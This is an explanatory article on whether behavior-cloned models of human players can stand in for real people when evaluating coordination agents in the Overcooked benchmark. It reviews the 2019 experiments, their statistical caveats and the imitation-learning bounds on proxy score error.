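# Can a learned model of a human partner replace real people when testing coordination agents?

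## How coordination agents are tested with a simulated person

A coordination agent is an AI agent whose score depends on how well it acts with a partner it does not control. Examples include a household robot that shares a kitchen with its owner and a software teammate in a video game. Researchers can test directly how well such an agent works with people by having people play with it. Often, though, they first use a human proxy, a program that takes the human's part in the test. This program is usually trained on recordings of people.

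Much of this work follows the pattern set by Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, recorded people playing it in pairs, and fitted a proxy for a human player to the recordings. The game has been a standard test ever since. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

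### Why a partner's mistakes matter more in cooperation

Programs trained only against other programs, often copies of themselves, have done very well against human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why the same training can fail when an agent has to cooperate with a person. In each tree, the agent chooses left or right, then the person also chooses left or right, and a number at the end gives the agent's payoff.

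In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3. The person then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. Mistakes by the opponent can only raise the agent's payoff, so the plan guarantees at least 3.

The cooperative tree has no such floor. Both players want a high number, and the best outcome, 8, is on the left. The agent goes left, assuming its partner will choose the branch that leads to 8. The person takes the other branch, and the team gets 1, the worst outcome in the tree. An agent that had allowed for this error could have gone right and avoided that outcome. A flawless partner is therefore a poor substitute for a person in tests. A useful test partner has to make mistakes where people make them and act the way people do.

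### The Overcooked kitchen

Two cooks move around a small grid of floor cells, counters, pots and dispensers. At every timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", which has a different effect depending on what the cook is facing. To make a soup, the pair must put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, move the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns a shared reward of 20, so a score of 200 means ten soups. An episode lasts 400 timesteps in the version by Carroll and colleagues. The cooks can also block each other, because neither moves if both try to enter the same cell at once (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

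Five layouts became standard, and they pose different coordination problems. *Cramped Room* is a single tight space where the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop with onions, dishes and the serving counter in one corner and the pots in the opposite one, so the cooks need to agree on a direction of travel. In *Forced Coordination*, a counter separates the cooks. One has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving counter, so neither can deliver a soup alone. *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop around a central counter, where the efficient but not obvious method is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

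In *Asymmetric Advantages* each cook has a complete kitchen, but one is closer to the onions and the other is closer to the serving counter. The cooks do best if each sticks to the job that is easier from their side. Carroll and colleagues use this layout to illustrate the cooperative game tree. In their example, one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The person is well placed to fetch onions but is standing by the dishes and seems about to serve the soup. An agent that assumes optimal play keeps walking to its own dish dispenser to serve the same soup, and nobody fills the pot.

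The rules vary somewhat between papers, so raw scores from different studies are rarely comparable. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), players cook tomatoes, scores count deliveries instead of points, and episodes last 540 timesteps with simulated partners but 300 with people. Zhang and colleagues give their human participants 200 timesteps.

### Returns, partners and conventions

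The return is the total reward that a team collects in one episode. Chance affects it, since both players may choose actions at random to some degree, so researchers work with the expected return, the average over many episodes. For agent A with partner P:

J(A, P) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r_t is the team's reward at timestep t, T is the length of the episode, and E stands for the average. This number measures the agent and its partner together, so the same agent can score well or badly depending on the partner P. One agent that Strouse and colleagues trained only with fully trained partners made 4.7 deliveries per episode with a human proxy, 6.9 with a varied set of skilled programs, and 1.0 with partners that acted at random.

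Self-play means training or testing an agent A with copies of itself, with score J(A, A). In cross-play, the partner B comes from a separate training run, and the score is J(A, B). Because the two seats in a game may differ, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average each pair's score over both seatings. They also subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. A large difference is a sign that the agents rely on conventions.

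A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it helps only if both partners follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving. Some training runs settle on swerving left and others on swerving right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Overcooked agents form similar conventions. In the Coordination Ring layout, Zhang and colleagues found that when holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some of their self-play agents preferred to move clockwise and others counterclockwise.

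*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show that agents can score perfectly in self-play but very poorly in cross-play, where they are paired with agents from separate training runs. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1.0 with themselves, but two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that stands out.

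Hu and colleagues coined the term zero-shot coordination for cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first. In the strict version, they assume that neither side has data about the other's behavior and that both designers are preparing for exactly this situation. Researchers working on Overcooked use the term more loosely, and the new partner may be a person who has not prepared at all.

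An agent's best response to a partner is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected return with that partner. If a partner always pulls the fourth lever, the best response is to pull the fourth lever. Hu and colleagues point out that if we could accurately predict what people do in every situation, coordinating with them would become a matter of finding a best response to that prediction. Human proxies are an attempt to make such a prediction.

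### From recorded games to a human proxy

Behavior cloning is the usual way to make a proxy. It uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the action a person took in a given game situation.

Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play in pairs and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded incomplete games and those in which a pair scored less than roughly what one cook could score alone, which left between 12 and 17 games per layout. They randomly divided these games into two groups, then split each game into two recordings, one for each player, so every timestep gave two examples of a situation and the action the player took.

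A program then turned each situation into 64 numbers, such as the distance to the partner, to the nearest onion and to the nearest pot in each state of readiness. These numbers feed a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of examples, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the person's actual action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. If the person moved up, a network that gave "up" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that example, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The formula measures how well the network predicts single actions and does not include the number of soups.

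At each timestep, the program reads the current situation and draws an action according to the probabilities. The cloned cooks of Carroll and colleagues sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule by hand that made a cook take a random action after three timesteps in the same position.

Carroll and colleagues built a separate model from each of the two groups of games. One was the training model, which stands in for a human partner while a designer builds an agent. They placed it in the kitchen as part of the environment and let an agent learn by trial and error to earn reward beside it. They used the other model, the test proxy, to score the finished agents. The separation matters because an agent trained with the test proxy could learn its quirks. Zhang and colleagues still follow this procedure, with the same recordings and a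 70/30 split. That split leaves five recorded games for the test proxy in four of the layouts and three in Forced Coordination, which is not much evidence about how people in general cook.

### People, proxies and other test partners

Testing with simulated partners is cheaper, faster and more repeatable than testing with people, though the lower cost is perhaps the least important advantage. Zhang and colleagues paid 73 participants $11 each, about $800 in all. After an ethics board approved the study, each participant played six short episodes, one with each of six agents. Sessions had a median length of 34 minutes. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used programs as partners and ran 5,000 episodes per training method in most layouts. At that scale, a designer can test every version of an agent while it is still changing. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners as a "cheap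 proxy" to help them choose which agents to test with people.

Repeatability is the stronger argument. Human participants differ from one study to the next, and anyone who comes back has already practiced. A fixed program plays by the same probabilities for every laboratory. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) give the same reasons, cost and difficulty of reproduction, for building proxies for human players of the card game Hanabi.

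A cloned human is only one possible test partner. *ProAgent* (2023) names self-play agents and the human proxy as the two usual choices in earlier Overcooked research, and some studies add agents that follow hand-written rules or act at random. The table's cost and repeatability ratings come from Wang and colleagues, who were promoting their own method for generating partners and rated it well on every criterion.

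| Test partner | Repeatable | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | High | Too slow to consult at every step of development |
| Human proxy | Yes | Medium | Needs recordings and may imitate people badly |
| Self-play agents | Yes | Low | Often resemble the partners from the agent's own training |
| Rule-based agents | Yes | High | Someone must write new rules for each task |
| Random agents | Yes | Low | Represent only partners without skill |

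Of the four kinds of program, only the proxy takes its behavior directly from human data. This makes it a more plausible substitute for people than a self-play agent, but researchers need to test whether it is good enough, and the answer depends on what they want to conclude from the score.

### What a proxy score might support

The most demanding conclusion is that an agent will score about the same with people as it does with the proxy, for example about 160 points with each. Anyone deciding whether an agent is good enough to release needs the scores to match in this way, or at least needs a known correction for the difference.

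A researcher comparing training methods only needs the agents to rank in the same order with the proxy as with people. Suppose three agents score 160, 120 and 80 with the proxy and 110, 90 and 70 with people. The proxy scores are all too high, but the ranking is correct. Proxy scores that are nearly accurate can still give the wrong ranking if two agents are close together, because a small error is enough to swap them.

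A simulated person also can't report how people experience the agent. Zhang and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent adapted to them, got in their way or behaved in a frustrating way. A behavior-cloned cook can't answer such questions, and the game score is not a reliable guide to how people would answer them. In the human trials of Strouse and colleagues, two kinds of agent did not differ significantly in the number of soups they delivered with people, but participants significantly preferred one of them, a preference that even a proxy that reproduced every human score exactly would have missed.

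Two shortfalls can keep a proxy score from supporting any of these conclusions. One is the gap to the exact model, which is the score an agent loses with the test proxy because its designer built it with a different training model. Carroll and colleagues estimated this gap by training another agent with the test proxy itself, so that its training model was exact, and comparing the two agents' scores.

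The gap to people is the difference between an agent's score with the test proxy and its score with real people, J(A, P) − J(A, people). Only trials with people can measure it, and it may be large even if the agent's training model was exact.

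## An exact model, a learned model and real people: the 2019 experiments

Carroll and colleagues estimated the gap to the exact model in simulation and then ran a trial with 60 people. They nearly measured the gap to people as well, but the agents in the human trial differed slightly from those that produced the published simulation scores.

The researchers expected agents trained only with other programs to do much worse with people than with their usual partners. They also expected a model fitted to human data, even a crude one, to recover a good part of the loss.

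### Two models from one set of recordings

The training model and the test proxy have the same design. Each is a behavior-cloned network with 64 inputs that takes a random action when it gets stuck. They differ mainly in their recordings, which were split between them. The 16 games from Cramped Room, for example, left roughly eight for each model. A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues found the names "BC" and "human proxy" misleading because both models come from behavior cloning.

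Within each group of recordings, the researchers used 85% of the data to fit the network and 15% to check it. They did this five times with different random seeds, which gave five candidate training models and five candidate test proxies. They then picked one of each by hand, looking for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model when each played with a copy of itself. They reasoned that an imitation usually performs worse than the person it imitates, so the higher-scoring model should stand in for the person.

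That is a sensible guess, but it means the researchers' choice created part of the difference between the two models. They also chose by score with a copy rather than by closeness to the recorded people. Another pick from the same candidates might have given a larger or smaller gap to the exact model. The published scores rest on one pair of models per layout, so we can't tell from them how much the gap would have changed.

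In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most of the cloned cooks scored about as well with copies of themselves as an average person did with another person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored significantly lower, so a proxy score in those two layouts comes from playing with a partner that is weaker than the people it replaces.

### How each agent prepared for its partner

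Four kinds of agent learned by trial and error with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They received a complete map of the kitchen as 20 grids, instead of the 64 numbers that the cloned cooks used. Early in training, they also earned small extra rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot. These rewards shrank to zero as training went on, leaving only the reward for soups.

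Besides the self-play agent, the experiments included a population-trained agent, which came from a group of three networks that trained with one another. After each round, the training program replaced the worst network with a copy of the best one and slightly changed the copy's training settings. The researchers included this method because an agent trained with several partners might also work better with a person.

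The BC-trained agent started in self-play, and the researchers gradually replaced the copies of itself with the human model used for training. When they paired it with the human model from the start, in most layouts it settled into letting the model earn the reward alone and never became a good cook. In Cramped Room, the agent trained purely in self-play for the first 500,000 timesteps and exclusively with the human model after 3 million. It needed no self-play phase in Forced Coordination, because neither cook can earn anything there without the other.

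The agent that the researchers call the "gold standard" was trained with the same settings, but its partner was the test proxy, so it had unlimited practice with the program later used to score it. The table also includes three planning programs and the cloned cook, used directly as an agent.

| Agent | Partner it prepared for | Scored with the proxy | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Yes | Yes |
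| Population-trained | Other agents in a group of three | Yes | Yes |
| BC-trained | Training model | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned cook | None, it imitates recorded actions | Yes | No |
| Gold standard | Test proxy | Yes | No |
| Joint planner | A partner that follows the best joint plan | Two layouts | No |
| Planner with the training model | Training model | Two layouts | No |
| Planner with the exact model | Test proxy | Two layouts | No |

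### Scores with the test proxy

Carroll and colleagues averaged each learning agent's score over 100 episodes and repeated the training five times. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. Their scores fell so far when they were paired with the proxy that they struggled to match the cloned cook, which only imitates people and doesn't try to suit its partner. The BC-trained agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard.

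Self-play pairs scored higher than the gold-standard agent did with the proxy. This comparison separates two possible reasons for a low score with the proxy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a self-play pair scores 200, the gold-standard agent scores 150 with the proxy, and the self-play agent scores 80 with the proxy. The self-play agent loses 50 points because the proxy is a slower and clumsier cook, which keeps even an agent trained with it from reaching 200. It loses the other 70 because it prepared for the wrong partner. Without the gold-standard agent, one could attribute the whole 120-point drop to the proxy's poor cooking.

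The researchers watched the games to see how preparing for the wrong partner hurt the agents' play. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. If the partner was filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top one, which nobody was filling. The BC-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually relied on one direction of travel and kept colliding with partners who came the other way. The BC-trained agent stuck to the shorter path when it carried a plate to the pot, but it tended to follow the partner's choice of route when it carried onions. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation, but the observations fit the scores, because an agent trained with a human model will have met a partner who uses both pots and walks both ways.

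The difference in score between the BC-trained agent and the gold standard estimates how much is lost by training with a learned model instead of the exact one. The researchers attribute this loss to differences between the training model and the proxy. That probably explains most of it, since both agents had the same training settings. However, PPO doesn't always find the best response to a partner. In one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, training worked poorly and the agent left most of the hard work to the human model. In the other seat, a team that included the proxy outscored a team of two trained agents, which suggests that reinforcement learning had trouble with the proxy's role. The gold standard is therefore the best score this training method reached with the proxy, and a better method might have scored higher.

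### Planning with the right model and the wrong one

The researchers repeated the comparison with planning programs, which search for a good sequence of actions instead of learning one through practice. The joint planner computes a plan for both cooks that covers the next three soup deliveries. It takes only the first action of its own part, observes what the partner did, and plans again. Each new plan still relies on the partner to carry out the other half perfectly.

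The other two planners use a model of the partner to predict its action in each possible situation, then search for their own best actions given those predictions. One uses the training model, and the other uses the test proxy itself, so its predictions are exactly right.

This kind of search takes so much computation that the researchers could run it in only two layouts. Paired with a copy of itself, the joint planner outscored the self-play agents trained by reinforcement learning. Paired with the proxy, it fell far below the gold standard. Much of the loss seemed to come from speed, since the planner assumed efficient movement and the proxy moved as slowly as people do. A planner given an exact model of the proxy scored higher, but one given the training model often got stuck and earned little or nothing.

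Part of the reason is that Carroll and colleagues, to keep the search manageable, removed the randomness from both cloned cooks, so that each always took its most probable action. This can turn a small difference between the two models into complete disagreement. Suppose the training model gives "left" a probability of 45% and "stay put" 40%, while the test proxy has these two numbers the other way round. The two would behave almost alike if they sampled their actions from these probabilities, but if each always takes its top choice, they will disagree every time this situation arises, and the planner will wait for the proxy to step left when it never does.

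With no randomness in the planner, the proxy or the kitchen, the pair takes the same actions each time a situation recurs, so a loop of this kind continues until the episode ends.

The inexact model alone does not explain the planner's collapse, because the BC-trained learning agent faced the same kind of mismatch, but with randomness left in, and still did well. The planning scores are also rougher than the others. Each episode lasted only 100 timesteps, and the researchers multiplied the result by four, which counts the slow start, before any soup is ready, four times. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can do very well with an exact model and fail with one from the same source if the agent's method leaves no room for error.

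Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the BC-trained agent did better just because it had practiced in a wider range of situations. A cloned cook acts more randomly than a trained agent, so it leads its partner into more situations. If that explained the result, any erratic partner would have served as well as a human model. But population training should also make an agent more robust, and it didn't help. The joint planner can compute a new plan from any situation, yet it still did badly with the proxy.

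The planner is the better evidence. Lack of practice can't explain its poorer performance, so its wrong expectations about the partner must account for much of the loss. A population of three networks with the same architecture is a weak test of whether variety helps, and the researchers acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

### The trial with 60 people

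For the human trial, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or BC-trained. The BC-trained agent scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases, a person and the BC-trained agent scored significantly more than two people playing together.

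The researchers tested for an overall difference between the three agents with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and controlled for layout and player position. Differences this large would be rare if all three agents were equally good (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the BC-trained agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

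As the proxy tests had indicated, agents trained with a human model did better with people, though the advantage was smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around a rigid agent, which their proxy can't do. They also think the training model was too poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two layouts where the cloned cooks had already scored badly.

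The p-values make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The figure of 224 in the test is far larger than the number of participants, so the analysis must have counted each game as separate evidence, even when one person played several. If someone who cooks well in one layout tends to cook well in the others, the true uncertainty is greater. A reviewer of the version that Carroll and colleagues submitted also pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two layouts. Another reviewer worried that participants might improve over the session, because everyone played the layouts in the same order. That should not favor any agent, since the order was the same for all three groups, but it makes comparisons between layouts harder to interpret.

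The result also depends on which games are included. After reviewing the recordings, the researchers removed 41 games, about one in seven if every participant played all five games. Some were incomplete or had a participant who took no actions. In many others, the person made little effort to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers guessed that these participants, who knew their partner was an AI, were trying to find out what would break it.

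The exclusions were fairly even, with 15 games removed for the population-trained agent, 11 for the self-play agent and 15 for the BC-trained agent. With those games restored, the BC-trained agent still beat the population-trained agent (p < .01), but its advantage over self-play just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06). The researchers also report p < .01 for the overall test, although its result, F(2,250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p-value of about .018.

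Both versions of the data have arguments in their favor. Games with someone who ignores the task show little about how well an agent cooperates with a willing partner. But people who experiment with an unfamiliar machine are also real users, and a proxy fitted to cooperative pairs has no examples of that behavior to imitate. Carroll and colleagues had also dropped the weakest pairs from the recordings used to fit the proxy. Both the proxy and the main human result therefore reflect people who were making an effort.

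The main difficulty in comparing the paper's proxy scores with its human scores is that they come from different versions of the agents. After the human trial, the researchers found better training settings and used them to produce new simulation results, but they did not repeat the trial. The difference between the proxy score and the human score for the same kind of agent therefore includes both the gap between the proxy and people and the effect of the new settings, and the paper doesn't separate the two. The settings changed only slightly, so the general pattern probably still holds, but the exact size of the gap can't be recovered from these scores.

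### A simulated human with known rules

In the 2019 experiments, the test proxy was a learned model, so nobody could compare the training model with the true rules of human play. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, wrote the rules themselves by building a simulated human and treating it as the real one. They recorded its play as if they had run a study with 20 pairs of participants. They could then check how accurate each training model was and how much each agent lost by using it.

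Their simulated human greedily picks its next task, such as fetching an onion, and plans a route to complete it. At each timestep, it has a 50% chance of doing nothing. The researchers chose this figure to match recordings of people, in which about half of all actions are waits because the game runs too fast for most players. They also tried two versions with random errors in movement and in the choice of task, and reported similar results from preliminary experiments.

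The task was harder for behavior cloning than the one in 2019. Yang and colleagues wanted a single model that would work in any of about 10 trillion small kitchen layouts. Designing suitable features by hand for so many kitchens would be very hard, so the network received the complete game state, as 910 numbers instead of the earlier 64. It learned from one game in each of 40 layouts, and the researchers tested it in five others that ranged from easy to hard.

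Plain behavior cloning failed in all five. When two copies of the cloned cook played together, they started the task but got stuck and never delivered a soup. Yet the model's prediction loss on new data was 1.60, about as good as that of models that could cook. Yang and colleagues found that it had learned to overestimate the probability of waiting. Overestimating waits is an easy way to lower the loss when half of the recorded actions are waits, and the model predicted waits better than the simulated human's own probabilities did.

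To fix this, they first trained an agent in self-play across the whole range of layouts, then used its weights as the starting point for behavior cloning. They call this an optimal behavior prior, because the model starts with near-optimal play and learns from the human data how people depart from it. These models earned scores much closer to those of the simulated human, with losses of 1.70 in the basic version and 1.61 when only the last layer of the network could change.

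To measure the corresponding gap to the exact model, Yang and colleagues then trained agents with each of these models and scored them with the simulated human. They compared these agents with a gold-standard agent trained directly with the simulated human in the test layout. The agents trained with the improved models did best in almost every layout, sometimes by a slim margin. The agent trained with plain behavior cloning did worse than one trained by ordinary self-play, the opposite of the 2019 result.

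Because all the agents began from a self-play network, the agent trained with plain behavior cloning started out as a competent cook. Practice with a bad model of its partner made it worse at working with that partner, so a model fitted to people is not always better than none. Human data helped in 2019 because the hand-made features and the focus on one layout at a time produced a usable model.

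The simulated human probably made self-play look better than it would with real people. In the main experiments its only error was waiting, so whenever it moved, it followed a sensible plan. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its strategy resembled a self-play agent's and that the main difference was speed. They argue that real players in these simple kitchens are similar, but they did not test any of the agents with people. The experiment is good evidence of how much a wrong training model can hurt performance when the true partner is known. It leaves open whether the improved models also lead to better cooperation with people.

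Even the gold-standard agent was not a perfect upper bound. Yang and colleagues found that agents trained across many layouts sometimes did better in a test layout than agents trained only there. The gold-standard agent had also trained in a single layout, so it may have missed a better way of playing with its partner, despite having unlimited access to it. This weakness, which the 2019 gold standard shares, can make the measured gap to the exact model too small.

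### What an exact-model score measures

Write P for the test proxy, G for an agent trained with it, and B for an agent trained with a different model. The gap to the exact model is then

J(G, P) − J(B, P)

Both scores come from play with the same partner, P, so the difference between them is the score lost by training with the wrong model, apart from any failure of the training method to find a best response. A designer can use this difference to decide whether a better training model is worth the effort. More recordings or better features might help if the difference is large, but if it is close to zero, a more accurate copy of the proxy can improve the score only slightly.

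This formula doesn't include scores with real people, so it can't measure the gap between those scores and scores with the proxy. Suppose G scores 160 with the proxy and B scores 150, so B loses only 10 points because its model is inexact. With people, B might score 90 because the proxy lacks habits that real cooks have, or 170 because people adjust to B in ways the proxy can't.

A small gap to the exact model is especially weak evidence when the two models share a method. In 2019 both models learned from people recruited in the same way, and both used the same inputs and the same kind of network. Neither could adapt its play to the agent, and both played poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The difference between G and B does not show errors that the models share, however much those errors matter to a person. Carroll and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they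 wrote that their training model was in all likelihood closer to the test proxy than to a real human.

An exact model can even be a disadvantage. The gold-standard agent could learn the peculiarities of one cloned cook, such as its random moves when stuck. Some of what it learned may be useless or harmful with people. The BC-trained agent scored lower with the proxy but might have been the better partner for a person. A trial with both agents could have settled this, but the 60 participants never played with the gold standard.

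## Why a model that predicts people well can still give wrong scores

Behavior cloning trains a proxy to predict one action at a time, but researchers use the proxy to score agents over whole games. Small prediction errors can grow into a large error in the score, because a game contains hundreds of actions and one wrong action can change the rest of the game. The tested agent can also lead the proxy into situations that the recorded people never faced.

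*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in models that predict a system's next state. More accurate one-step predictions did not always lead to better control. The paper uses the term "objective mismatch" for optimizing one measure in the hope that another will improve with it.

### From one action to a whole game

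How far an agent's score with a proxy can be from its score with a person depends partly on how differently the proxy and the person act. Total variation distance measures this difference in a given situation. It is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the person's probability of taking the action and the proxy's. If the person goes left or up with probability 0.50 each, and the proxy goes left with probability 0.45 and up with 0.55, the distance is 0.05. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the person never takes any action that the proxy might take.

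Agent A plays in two identical kitchens, with the person in one and the proxy in the other. We can draw the two partners' actions jointly, which is called a coupling, so that they match as often as possible while each partner keeps its own probabilities. In the example, both partners go left in 45% of draws and both go up in 50%. In the remaining 5%, the person goes left and the proxy goes up. The lowest possible mismatch rate always equals the total variation distance.

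Suppose this distance is at most e at every timestep, whatever has happened in the game so far. Both kitchens start in the same state, and we give A and the game the same random draws in both. The two games then stay identical for as long as the partners' actions match. The probability that they match at all T timesteps is at least (1 − e)^T, so:

P(the games diverge) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ Te

Games that never diverge have the same score. Those that do can differ by at most R, the range between the lowest and highest possible returns. This limits the gap to people:

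|J(A, P) − J(A, people)| ≤ R · [1 − (1 − e)^T] ≤ RTe

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use nearly the same bound for imitation in general. Their bound is the range of returns multiplied by the probability that the imitator and the original ever choose different actions during an episode. They draw the two actions independently, so coupling them instead gives a tighter bound when both act partly at random. Their result applies here because the tested agent is part of the proxy's environment.

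For an Overcooked episode of 400 timesteps with returns between 0 and 200, the bound gives these limits:

| Largest difference per timestep (e) | Chance of divergence, at most | Score error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 196 points |
| 0.001 | 33% | 66 points |
| 0.000125 | 5% | 10 points |

A 1% difference between the proxy and people at each timestep guarantees almost nothing about the accuracy of the score. To guarantee an error of no more than 10 points, the proxy can differ from people in only about one action in 8,000, or one action every 20 episodes.

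### Compounding error and harmless differences

The idea behind this bound comes from research on imitation learning, in which programs learn a task from demonstrations. Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails for an imitator because its actions affect what it sees next. A mistake can lead it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. They showed that these compounding errors lead to a bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

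*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound as T²ε, where ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. The penalty at each timestep is between 0 and 1, so the total penalty has a range of T, and T²ε has the same form as RTe. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to make a mistake and more timesteps in which a mistake can add to the penalty.

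*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation in which the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and an imitator that never recovers loses everything from that step on. Applied to Overcooked, this reasoning gives a smaller loss than the table does, because the team keeps the soups it has already delivered. If a pair would earn 200 points at a steady rate but earns nothing after the first mismatch, it loses about 35 points, instead of 66, at a difference of 0.001 per timestep.

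In some tasks, compounding errors lower the score by as much as the T²ε bound allows, but many differences in a kitchen are harmless. A proxy may go left around a counter where a person would go right, and if both routes are clear and equally long, the soup arrives at the same time. Ross and colleagues account for this with another bound, uTε, where u is the most a single different action can lower the score if the expert takes over right afterward.

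A team that scores 200 points per episode loses about half a point for each wasted timestep. If no mismatch loses more than that, an error rate of 0.001 changes the score by at most 0.2 points. If a mismatch can lose the team a whole soup, the score can change by up to 8 points. The same error rate can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on how easily the team recovers. To use this bound, researchers would need to know u, the most points one mismatch can lose, and measure the error rate in the situations that arise when the imitator plays.

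More recordings help, but perhaps slowly. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, doubling the number of recordings halves the imitator's worst-case loss. If the expert acts partly at random, as people do, halving that loss takes four times as many recordings. Both results assume that the type of model used can represent the expert exactly. A network that receives only the current state of the kitchen can't exactly represent a person who acts differently because they remember the last collision.

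### Situations that the tested agent creates

The value of e has to hold in games with the tested agent, but most proxies learn from recordings of people playing with other people. The tested agent therefore causes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those where it is used. Even a proxy that has learned perfectly how people treat each other may not predict how they treat a machine that won't move.

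Suppose two people block each other in a corridor in one of every 1,000 recorded timesteps, and the proxy is always wrong there but perfect everywhere else. Its average error on the recordings is 0.001. If the tested agent causes such a blockage in 50 of every 1,000 timesteps, the average error rises to 0.05, even though the proxy hasn't changed. In general, if an agent makes some situations up to 50 times as common as they were in the recordings, the average error can be up to 50 times as large. There is no such limit for situations that the recordings don't contain.

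*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) bounds the error in an agent's score when the agent is tested in an environment learned from data. One part of the bound is the model's error in the situations that the data cover, and the other is the difference between the tested agent and whoever produced the data. In the usual Overcooked recordings, a person filled the seat that the agent later takes. More games between people can reduce the model's error, but not the difference between those people and an agent that behaves oddly.

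Even unlimited recordings may not be enough. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a program that learns from demonstrations how to direct a group, as a navigation app directs drivers. They describe a game in which the program copies the demonstrations perfectly, but the demonstrations follow only one path. Once a player leaves that path, the demonstrations don't show what the expert would have recommended, and the possible harm grows with the length of the game.

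*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives a smaller example. One player's opening move decides which of two states comes next, and in the data that player always makes the same move. The data therefore doesn't show how the other player would act in the state that never comes up. A proxy for a human partner has the same problem when the agent being tested makes a move that isn't in the data, because the proxy couldn't have learned from that data how a person would respond.

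These papers are mostly about players with their own interests, but missing data causes the same difficulty when players share a goal. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves that behavior cloning in games with several players needs some coverage of the situations a deviating player can reach, even if the learner knows the rules exactly. For games with a suitable linear structure, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) shows that the data can cover the features that describe these situations instead of every situation. For example, a cloned cook that takes distances as input might apply what it learned about collisions near the pots to a collision near the onions, provided people react the same way in both places.

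### Evidence from simulated driving

Research on self-driving cars offers practical evidence, since a car's movements change what other drivers do. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that this effect was the main reason accurate predictions on fixed recordings did not reliably lead to good driving. Accuracy measured in an interactive simulation, where the car's choices affected the traffic, correlated significantly with driving performance. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) also found that a more accurate predictor did not always produce better driving. In some cases, models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better.

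Both studies used the predictions to help the car plan its own route, so they are only indirect evidence about test proxies. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, provide more direct evidence because they built simulated drivers from recordings of German motorways and let them drive. They compared each one with the recorded people on speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and speed relative to that car. A cloned driver with a simple neural network matched the human values most closely, yet had a crash rate of 63%.

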